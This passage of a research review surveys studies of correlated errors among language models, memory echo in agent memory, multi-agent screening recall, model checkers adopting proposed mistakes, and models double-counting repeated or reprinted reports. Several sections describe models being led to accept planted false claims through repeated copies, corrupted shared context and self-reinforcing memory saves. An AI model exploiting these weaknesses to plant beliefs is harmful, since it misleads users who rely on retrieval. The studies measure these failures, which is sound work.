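Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this process on 190 questions in four memory systems. They began by storing one old claim in each memory, which was the real answer to a different question and therefore wrong for this one. They then compared three histories:

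1. The system stored the claim once, and nothing else happened to it.
2. The system retrieved the claim six times without saving anything.
3. The system retrieved the claim six times and saved a new version after each retrieval.

They measured the share of the retrieved list that came from the old claim, giving more weight to higher places. In a list of five, the weights from first to fifth place are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. One exact copy in first place would give a share of 0.34, and copies in every place except the third would give 0.83.

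Retrieving the claim without saving anything made no difference, and its share of the retrieved list stayed at about 0.39 to 0.40. After six saves, its share was 0.93 in all four systems. Li and colleagues then added a verified correction to every memory. Without the saves, a model using the memory answered 98% of questions correctly. With them, it answered only 64% to 68% correctly and gave the old answer in 20% to 23% of cases. After the saving stopped, the old claim still made up about two-thirds of the list over 30 further searches.

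The experiment isolates saving as the cause, because the second and third histories had the same searches. But Li and colleagues built the histories themselves, with a wrong claim and a new copy after every search, and they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. A literature agent's stored finding may also be correct, in which case the copies would lead to overconfidence rather than a wrong answer. Some later notes also deserve their own weight, because they add information, as when the agent goes back to the erenumab paper and corrects a mistake in its earlier summary.

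### Models that read the same pages

Someone who distrusts one model might give the retrieved papers to several models and see whether they agree. The models then share their evidence, as well as any errors they have in common from training.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models sorted messages to a mental-health chatbot into seven categories, such as panic attack or no risk. Each model was tested with and without retrieved examples that clinicians had labelled. Retrieval raised the agreement of the weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, with each of the others by about 15 to 25 percentage points. For instance, its agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 61% to 75%.

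Much of the rise in agreement probably reflects better answers. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 48% to 73%, and two models that are both right will agree. If its errors had been unrelated to Claude's, the share of messages that both got right would have risen from 37% to 60%, more than agreement actually rose. The same calculation for GPT-5 mini gives a rise of 20 points, compared with an actual rise in agreement of 24. So the study provides little evidence that the shared examples caused shared errors. The study also used chat messages, and models may behave differently when they read scientific papers.

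Shared evidence can also lead models to agree on wrong answers. In *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models from three companies read the same corrupted context and agreed at a rate of 0.96, while almost always being wrong. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from having models answer from separate pieces of evidence, and that using models from different companies isn't enough. The evidence must also come from separate sources, which three papers on STRIVE do not provide.

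More copies don't always make the result worse, though. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and found that documents beyond the first had limited influence on whether the agents adopted a false conclusion.

### What agreement shows about missed papers

Agents also screen papers, with several of them going through a large set of candidates and passing the promising ones to a human expert, who decides which are relevant. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove that, even with unlimited data, there are limits to what broad agreement among the agents can show about how well they chose and how much they missed.

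Suppose all the agents judge papers from their abstracts, and 80% of papers with a certain kind of abstract are relevant. Any rule for combining the agents' judgments will be wrong about at least 20% of those papers, however many agents there are. The jurors who all see the same evidence have a similar problem. Now suppose that only 20% of such papers are relevant. The agents read the same abstracts as before, so they pass the same papers and agree just as often. The user can't tell from the agents' outputs which of the two cases is true.

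The expert's decisions show the agents' *precision*, the share of papers passed to the expert that are relevant. *Recall*, the share of all relevant papers that the agents found, remains unknown because the expert never sees the rejected papers. Records of which agent found which paper can put an upper limit on recall.

Say two agents screen 1,000 papers and pass 100 of them, and the expert accepts 60. Both agents found 20 of the accepted papers, agent A alone found another 20, and agent B alone found the remaining 20. Agent B therefore found half of A's 40 papers. If B was equally good at finding the relevant papers that A missed, it found half of those too. It found 20 of them, so there must have been 40, and both agents missed the other 20. In general,

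papers missed by both ≥ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both.

Here the formula gives at least 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 missed papers, so recall is at most 60/80, or 75%. The formula assumes that a relevant paper is no harder for B to find if A found it. This usually seems reasonable, because some papers are easier to find than others. In that case B will find less than half of what A missed, and more than 20 papers will have been missed.

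The assumption fails when agents specialize. If one agent looks for drug trials and the other for reports of side effects, they may find few of the same papers even if they miss none. Chang and Zhang suggest applying the formula within each specialism instead.

Little overlap between the agents is therefore a warning, but high overlap doesn't show that they found most of the relevant papers. If both agents had found 50 of the 60 papers and each had found five alone, the formula would estimate only 0.5 missed papers, and recall could be as high as 99%. But the overlap would be exactly the same if both agents had rejected every paper in Japanese and 40 of those papers were relevant, because the counts don't reflect relevant papers that neither agent can recognise. All 900 rejected papers could in principle be relevant, so the lower limit on recall is 60/960, or about 6%, whatever the overlap.

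To raise that limit without making assumptions about the agents, someone has to read a random sample of the rejected papers. Chang and Zhang compare this with adding another agent. In their example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submissions, and human experts accept 120 of those. Each reviewer found 30 of the 120 that the other two missed, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12. If we set aside the papers the third reviewer found, the formula gives at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 missed papers, so recall is between 13% and 44%.

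The venue can obtain 200 more expert reviews. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 acceptable papers, which is the 90 found by exactly one reviewer divided by the three existing reviewers. If experts instead read a random 192 of the 800 rejected submissions, they should find at least 36 acceptable ones, if the formula's assumption holds. They could also estimate the total number missed to within 50 papers, with 95% confidence. Adding the fourth reviewer may require far fewer expert reviews, but only the random sample can establish how many papers the others missed.

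Even a random sample of the rejected papers can't include a paper that never reached screening. If Semantic Scholar doesn't list a trial, three agents that search only Semantic Scholar will miss it, so it won't be among the 1,000 candidates or the papers rejected from them.

### A model as the second coder

After screening, reviewers extract data such as sample sizes and effect sizes from each paper. The usual advice is for two people to do this independently, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Jansen and colleagues (2025) found that language models were much faster at this work but varied in accuracy. They suggested calling in a second human only when the first disagrees with most of the models.

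Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026), questions whether the models would then be an independent check. Jansen and colleagues also recommend adjusting the prompts until the output improves. If the first coder does the adjusting, each change may bring the models closer to that person's reading of the papers. Their agreement would then reinforce the first coder's decisions instead of verifying them, and the second human would rarely see the data points that needed a fresh opinion.

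Suppose a coder enters 1,000 values and gets 50 wrong, a model gets 100 wrong, and whenever both are wrong about a value they make the same mistake. If their errors are unrelated, they share about 5 mistakes. The coder and the model then disagree on 140 values, and the second human can catch the coder's other 45 mistakes. Now suppose the coder has adjusted the prompts so that the model repeats 30 of the coder's mistakes, while still making 100 in total. The number of mistakes that nobody checks rises from 5 to 30, but agreement also rises, from 86% to 91%, so the process looks more reliable.

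Macnamara presents no data, and nobody in this debate has yet measured how much prompt adjustment increases shared errors. The concern is weaker when a model works from definitions fixed in advance and someone other than the first coder writes its prompts. Such a model could still catch many slips. Macnamara recommends preregistering those definitions. She also worries that a second human who sees only occasional disagreements won't know the literature well enough to resolve them.

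However independent the two coders are, their agreement only concerns what the paper reports, and adds no evidence that the trial was sound.

### What deep-research products disclose

The problems in CARA and ProClaim are easier to identify because their developers published the designs, but much less is public about the leading commercial products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research write search queries, read the results, look for gaps and produce long reports with citations. An outsider can open those citations but can't see how the product weighed them, including whether it merged two papers from one trial or counted both. Any claim that these products double count is therefore an inference from more open systems, whereas for Yuanbao there is an audit of real answers.

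Published tests of these products mostly don't check whether sources are independent. Zhao and colleagues compared their own test with eight groups of existing tests and training methods and judged that none of the eight targets independence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated the citations of 14 models by whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the stated fact. Two papers on STRIVE could pass all three checks without being independent of each other. Some research prototypes do consider independence, such as the one in *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which gives credit for corroboration only if the claims arrived through separate chains of sources.

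*Super Research* (2026) comes closer than most tests to detecting reliance on a single source, since it flags reports that take too many of their citations from one reference. But it counts each reference as a separate source, so a report that cited both STRIVE papers and a review of the trial once each would appear to draw evenly on three sources, even though all three depend on the same trial.

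## Why different models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies make the same mistakes when they answer from memory. If a reader asks two models whether several papers share a source, without giving them any papers, matching answers may therefore not be two independent judgments. Copies of one model shared most of their reading errors in Bara's test, and models that read the same pages can also err together.

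Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counts how often the two chose the same wrong answer. It uses multiple-choice results from two leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

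On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among each question's three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. The Hugging Face baseline is lower because over 80% of the questions have ten options, and two models choosing randomly among nine wrong answers would match 11% of the time. The questions with fewer options raise the average to 12.7%.

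Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on errors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement, even after they controlled for models being made by the same company.

### Tempting wrong answers

Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option gets 80% of wrong answers and the other two get 10% each. If two models choose independently in these proportions, their wrong answers will match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% on Helm.

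People can also choose the same wrong answers without copying each other. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) compared students' wrong answers in a physics test with known misconceptions. On seven of the hardest questions, nearly 90% of the wrong answers in each of two separate groups of students matched one misconception.

The models' answers are still statistically dependent for someone who doesn't know which questions are misleading. If one model is wrong, the question is more likely to be misleading, so the other model is more likely to be wrong too. Because this dependence comes from the questions, switching to a less similar model won't help if every model picks the same wrong option.

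In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found evidence that shared mistakes depend on the models as well as the questions. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how similar each pair's writing was by checking how much space a compression program saves when it stores the two models' answers to open-ended prompts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. All the pairs answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain the difference. The association was modest, but it held in the same direction on all ten benchmarks after adjusting for the models' accuracy.

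How often models make the same mistakes also varies by task. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, the models' wrong answers were spread about evenly over the wrong options.

### A law test and a vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance baseline, and one-third, the chance of picking a particular wrong option out of three, may be far too low. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would give 67% when two models miss a question and 63% when three do. *FinExam-10K* (2026) calculated such a baseline for hard finance exam questions. The median share was 92%, compared with about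 60% under random choice, so the law result is probably well above chance too.

A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. However, the vote scored almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 98%, so shared errors eliminated most of the potential gain. Voting was still useful to anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best.

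At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer, but the figure is no evidence of hidden knowledge. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Voting can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%.

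Pairwise correlations can completely miss failures that three or more models share. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and the questions fall into four equal groups. In one case, all three models succeed on the first group and a different pair fails on each of the others, so the three never fail together. In another, all three fail on the first group and a different model fails alone on each of the others, so they fail together on a quarter of the questions. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases.

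### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between each pair of models, and Spiro concludes that they amount to "a single oracle with noise".

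But zero is the wrong baseline here, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Say half of the events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to the outcomes or to each other. If their forecasts have a variance of 0.04, then since the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, the errors correlate at

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

These forecasters share no habits, yet their errors correlate more strongly than those of any pair in the study. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, because independence is defined with the truth held fixed.

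The direction of the errors is more convincing, because all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation, since it stayed at 0.78 on average after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Many systems ask one model the same question several times and treat repeated answers as a sign of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this practice using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers, using questions from a difficult science test and a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between how often a model repeated an answer and whether that answer was right was positive but weak, ranging from 0.20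 to 0.59 across comparisons. When the largest model gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

Ding also compared that model, GPT-4.1, with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions:

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
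| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The baseline comes from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. This accounts for a model's preference for certain letters, but not for some wrong options being more tempting than others. The result for Opus wasn't statistically significant, and with only 12 to 15 questions per pair, a few different answers could change any of these percentages considerably. There were six questions out of 46 that all four models got wrong. On one of those, they all answered D where the official answer was B, so the official answer may be wrong.

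### Answer letters and shared seeds

Models' preferences for certain answer letters are a problem in multiple-choice tests. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for one of the two models tested, though the uncertainty ranges for those figures overlap. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer it labeled.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, investigated how preferences for certain answer letters can look like shared ignorance. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, the questions that need it should be right or wrong together across models. Ali looked for such groups in 24 models' answers to 500 multiple-choice questions. The strongest pattern, apart from overall skill, followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern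 moved with the letters instead of staying with the questions.

Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Without it, the main pattern was no stronger than differences in skill could produce, though a smaller pattern remained. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the answer in each of the four positions. The remaining effect was borderline and depended on Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

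A shared *seed* can create a similar pattern within one model. The seed determines the random numbers a model uses to choose between likely next words. Ali found no groups of questions that were right or wrong together in any of 12 runs when every answer had a separate seed. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a run had the same seed, because the same random numbers favoured the same answer letters. They also appeared when all the questions in a run had the same worked examples, in one case because the model copied the letters of the examples' answers.

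These findings don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured whether two models choose the same wrong option on a given question. But a strong letter preference could inflate that measure. If two models choose A for 81% of their guesses and divide the rest evenly, they will match on about 76% of the questions that both get wrong and whose answer isn't A. A preference as mild as the avoidance of D in Ding's test would raise the rate of chance matches only from 33% to about 35%.

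Extreme preferences for certain answer letters are a serious concern in small models. They are less likely to explain why accurate models are more alike, unless those models also have strong letter preferences. Shared random seeds are also unlikely to explain agreement between different companies' models, since each company's systems normally draw their own random numbers.

Models also share errors on questions without lettered options, such as Chen's mathematics problems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.591, after adjusting for a general trend with the size of the number. By the formula for the effective number of reports, estimates from 30 such models are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 0.591 × 29), or about 1.65, independent estimates. The letter findings are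 a good reason to distrust multiple-choice results from tests that never reordered the options, but most of the case for shared errors still holds.

### What might cause shared errors

Shared ancestry is the easiest cause to study, because researchers can compare models from the same family with models from different ones. Among models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture added about eight. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 within families of models that interpret images, and 0.53 between families. Chen found a smaller gap on a mix of tests (0.53 compared with 0.46), and the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference. Known ancestry explains some shared error, but unrelated models still make many of the same mistakes.

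Public information about models' ancestry may also be incomplete. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Shared training text is a plausible cause because developers use much of the same internet material. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected if it simply reproduced the text. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution slightly less than 50%. A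 widespread misconception may therefore survive training more easily than scattered errors, although the models did somewhat disfavour one of the false rules.

Krestnikov's experiments examine one model at a time, so they don't test whether two models trained on the same text make the same mistakes. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data two small models shared. More overlap made the models' internal representations more alike, but the study didn't count shared errors. Evidence from existing models is harder to interpret. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models from different countries agreed slightly more than models from the same country about which sentences to select from a document. This is evidence against the idea that models agree because they were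 trained on text particular to their country, but developers in different countries may use many of the same web pages.

Similar later training could also make models alike. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers. Spiro suggests that this could give models from different companies similar forecasting habits, but didn't test this idea. Later training could also reduce shared errors, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that it removes some common misconceptions.

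*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) examined errors in labelling political texts. Two generative models both mislabelled an average of 52% of the documents that either one mislabelled, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The overlap was only about a quarter between the generative models and RoBERTa, an older type of model that learned the task from labelled examples. This hints that later training contributes to the shared errors, but RoBERTa differs from the generative models in too many ways to isolate later training as the cause.

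The effect of faulty questions is easier to test, because researchers can remove them. The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having a wrong official answer. Removing them changed the shared error by only 5.3%, so they weren't the main source of that error. Faulty questions may matter more among the hardest questions in a test. Of the ten hardest in the law test, two relied on a document that the models didn't have, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

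Misleading questions might also explain why accurate models are more alike. As models improve, they stop missing the easier questions, and the ones they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) found that some wrong options are the most likely choice for models at a particular skill level. Two companies' models could therefore make the same mistakes simply because both had reached that level.

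### Why a similar model is a poor checker

Instead of asking a second model the same question, a user might show it the first model's answer and see whether it objects. Kawada and Kellis found that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily when it was already inclined to give that answer. Their law can be written as

odds afterwards = (odds before)ʷ × boost.

The odds compare the proposed answer with the correct one. The model starts with the odds it already gave the proposed answer, weights them by w, and adds a boost because someone proposed it. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and the boost is the likelihood ratio. In nine models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier odds less weight than they would under Bayes' rule. The formula is an approximation, since the proposal also boosted other answers.

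Suppose w is 0.4 and the boost is 5. If the model initially gave a wrong answer twice the probability of the correct one, the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one become 2⁰·⁴ × 5, or about 6.6 to 1. If it gave another wrong answer a thousandth of the correct one's probability, the same boost raises those odds to only about 0.3 to 1. The model will therefore probably give the first wrong answer but not the second, even if both come from the same source.

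Kawada and Kellis had nine models solve arithmetic problems repeatedly without help and recorded each model's most common wrong answer. They then showed each model either that answer or another wrong number about as far from the correct answer and equally easy to reject by its last digit. All nine models adopted their own usual mistake more often than the other number. Gemma-4-31B adopted its usual mistake 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the other wrong numbers. The gap was much smaller in models that accepted almost anything.

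It is reasonable for a checker to give more credence to a proposed answer it already finds likely, but how much more should depend on which model proposed it. If the first model has the same habits as the checker, it is likely to make the same mistakes, so its proposing one of them is weak evidence and should raise the checker's confidence only slightly. The models in the experiment instead gave their usual mistakes extra weight, more than their earlier view of those answers would predict.

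We can illustrate the effect with Gemma's figures. Suppose one model makes 100 mistakes and a second model checks its work. If 33 of the mistakes are ones the checker usually makes itself, it will adopt about 26 of the 100. If 60 are, it will adopt about 42. The checker's general ability is the same in both cases, but it catches fewer mistakes when it tends to make the same ones as the first model.

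When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Even a checker that recognises a mistake may not act on it. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models proposed solutions to logic puzzles that broke at least one of the puzzle's rules. When asked for a separate verdict and allowed to show their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of these solutions. But when asked to solve the puzzles with a proposed solution in view, the same models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Asking for a separate verdict is therefore safer than assuming that a model would have corrected any mistake it could detect.

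### When agreement still helps

Agreement between accurate models is still good evidence. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, their errors correlate at 0.4, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both miss. They are both right on 70.4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6.2%. When they agree, they are right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for one model alone and the 98% we would expect if their errors were unrelated and they chose wrong answers at random.

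The gain is far smaller for inaccurate models. If each model is right 40% of the time and the other figures stay the same, an answer they agree on is right 48% of the time. A user therefore needs to know how accurate the models are on similar questions before relying on their agreement.

Repeated answers from one model can also help decide how much computing to use. Ding found that stopping once a model's answers reached a consensus required 60% fewer samples on average, with no increase in errors. But for improving the answer, a response from a second model is usually more informative than another from the first. In the study of numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, which made the pair as informative as 1.05 independent estimates. Two answers from different models were as informative as 1.26. Chen found that a varied group of models did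 better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

Disagreement between models can also help reveal errors. In one of Ali's additional analyses, comparing Qwen2.5-7B's answers with those of two larger models identified its errors better than comparing 100 of its own answers with each other.

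## Whether language models discount repeated evidence

People often fail to discount reports that share a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked participants to estimate a number from several computer-generated reports, some of which partly repeated a signal they had already seen. Many participants treated the reports as independent and so gave the repeated signal too much weight. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several articles supporting a claim. Readers were about as confident in the claim when all the articles relied on one primary source as when each relied on a different one.

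### Paraphrases and repeated tables

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, looked for the same mistake in language models. He collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, with about nine web passages for each. On a sample of 200 questions, he gave four models up to ten passages that all contradicted the answer the model had given without any passages. Depending on the condition, the passages were either from different web pages or a language model's paraphrases of a single passage.

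| Model | Changed its answer, distinct passages | Changed its answer, paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

A paraphrase of a passage the model has already read adds almost no new evidence, so it should take fewer distinct passages than paraphrases to change a model's answer. When models changed their answers, they needed an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct passages, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. For Llama, distinct passages were more persuasive when it saw only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the list grew.

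Style probably doesn't explain why the paraphrases won, at least for Llama, since a single paraphrase persuaded it less often than a single web passage did. Style was a possible explanation because a language model had written the paraphrases, and earlier research found that models favour machine-written text.

Repetition had less influence when the evidence was mixed. When the models started with one passage on each side, they changed their answers less often, and Llama responded more to distinct passages than to paraphrases. In the smaller models, paraphrases sometimes still had the stronger effect. Naphade suggests that search systems deliberately retrieve dissenting passages, which would at least avoid one-sided evidence, where repetition does the most harm.

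Asking the model what persuaded it does not reliably reveal the problem. Naphade asked Llama which passage's removal would change its answer most, then removed each passage in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine passages.

Naphade's passages did not identify their publishers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) included that information. They gave 13 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and asked which value was correct. When the tables were attributed to different kinds of source, most models preferred values from government agencies and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users.

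The researchers then had a government agency contradict social media users in three ways, and measured how far each arrangement moved the models' answers from the simple one-against-one case:

| Social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

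All 13 models switched to the social media version with either repeated table, but kept preferring the government's version when the table appeared only once. The first and last arrangements contain the same information, two users and one set of facts, so the models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared. They double-counted one user's repeated table. They also gave little weight to a second user when the table wasn't repeated, which would be undercounting if the two users had separate knowledge.

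Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually didn't fully restore the models' original preferences. Further training of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, helped more. They trained it to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition, and added a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between governments and social media users, neither of which appeared in the training examples, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

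A model trained this way might also ignore corroboration. After training, responses to two users with separate tables became more similar to responses to two users named above one table. That is right if one user copied the other, but wrong if each checked the facts. The experiment can't separate these cases because it didn't specify how the users knew what they reported. The models also had to choose an answer immediately, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

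### Reprinted news

Newspapers often reprint the same news-agency story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common this is in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Its software split the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It linked two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of their combined sequences appeared in both.

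The software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and many copies were missing. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers labelled, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 9 came from a press release or a site that republishes other outlets' articles. In the remaining 27, only standard text such as a login page matched. Deleting standard text removed most of these false matches, and the overall share stayed at 18.9%.

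Metales and colleagues then tested how four models judged claims about invented people, such as where a made-up person was born. Each report was one sentence under the name of an invented outlet. The models had no other evidence, so they couldn't tell the researchers' lies from their truths, and accepted both at nearly the same rates. The table gives the share of 80 lies that each model accepted:

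| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Three copies of a report should be no more persuasive than one. But giving phi4 three copies instead of one raised its acceptance rate from 21% to 90%, and Llama's increase was nearly as large. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after one report, so its rate could hardly rise further. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could have been due to chance.

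Part of the effect came from the outlets' names. When all three copies came from the same outlet, phi4 accepted 62% of the lies and Llama accepted none. Llama apparently accepted a claim only when several outlets carried it, even if they all printed the same sentence.

Acceptance rates can exaggerate a change in confidence. A judge that is 45% confident in every claim rejects them all, and if copies raise its confidence to 55%, it accepts them all. Metales and colleagues partly addressed this by letting two of the models answer "Unsure". With one report, phi4 accepted 33% of the lies and was unsure about the rest, but with three copies it accepted 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59%, so it also seems to count copies. The forced choice between true and false had largely hidden this. With three different wordings, Gemini accepted every lie.

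Different wording is a clue that reports are separate, but Bara's test of text comparison showed how unreliable it can be.

Copies were much less persuasive when they contradicted what the models had already learned. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of these false claims from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models adopt a proposed answer more readily if they were already likely to give it. But phi4 also resisted true updates. When a fact it had learned had since changed, three copies of the news raised its acceptance only from 5% to 20%.

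Llama and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten copies of a report than with three, but still far more than with one, so even if they were discounting the repeats, it wasn't much of a safeguard. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and without those answers it accepted 61% of the lies with ten copies. Llama's drop may be due to the length of the prompt, because it accepted only 40% of the lies when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports.

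### Telling the model that reports share a source

Telling models about the copying did not reliably stop them from accepting lies. Metales and colleagues added a note to some prompts explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. With three copies and the note, Llama accepted 74% of the lies and phi4 82%, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate without the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also given the note, accepted 79% with three copies and 20% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

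Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, though its result can look like success. It treated the shared source as a reason to reject the claim, when it should have counted the source once. Three reprints are still one report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, so it should have accepted about as many after three reprints. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people.

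The overcorrection depends on which answers the model can choose from. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, close to the 89% rate for claims with a single report. A prompt that forces a choice between true and false can therefore make a sensible loss of confidence look like disbelief.

The format of the information also matters. The researchers replaced the note with a small table that listed each report's outlet and original wire story, without saying how to use it. With three copies, Llama's acceptance rate fell to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 49%, both lower than with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 1%, and phi4's was still 88%.

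A false label about whether reports are independent can make a model too skeptical. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. If a literature agent wrongly labels three separate trials as one, a model like this may discard real corroboration. Describing three identical reports as independent did not make any model significantly more likely to accept the claim.

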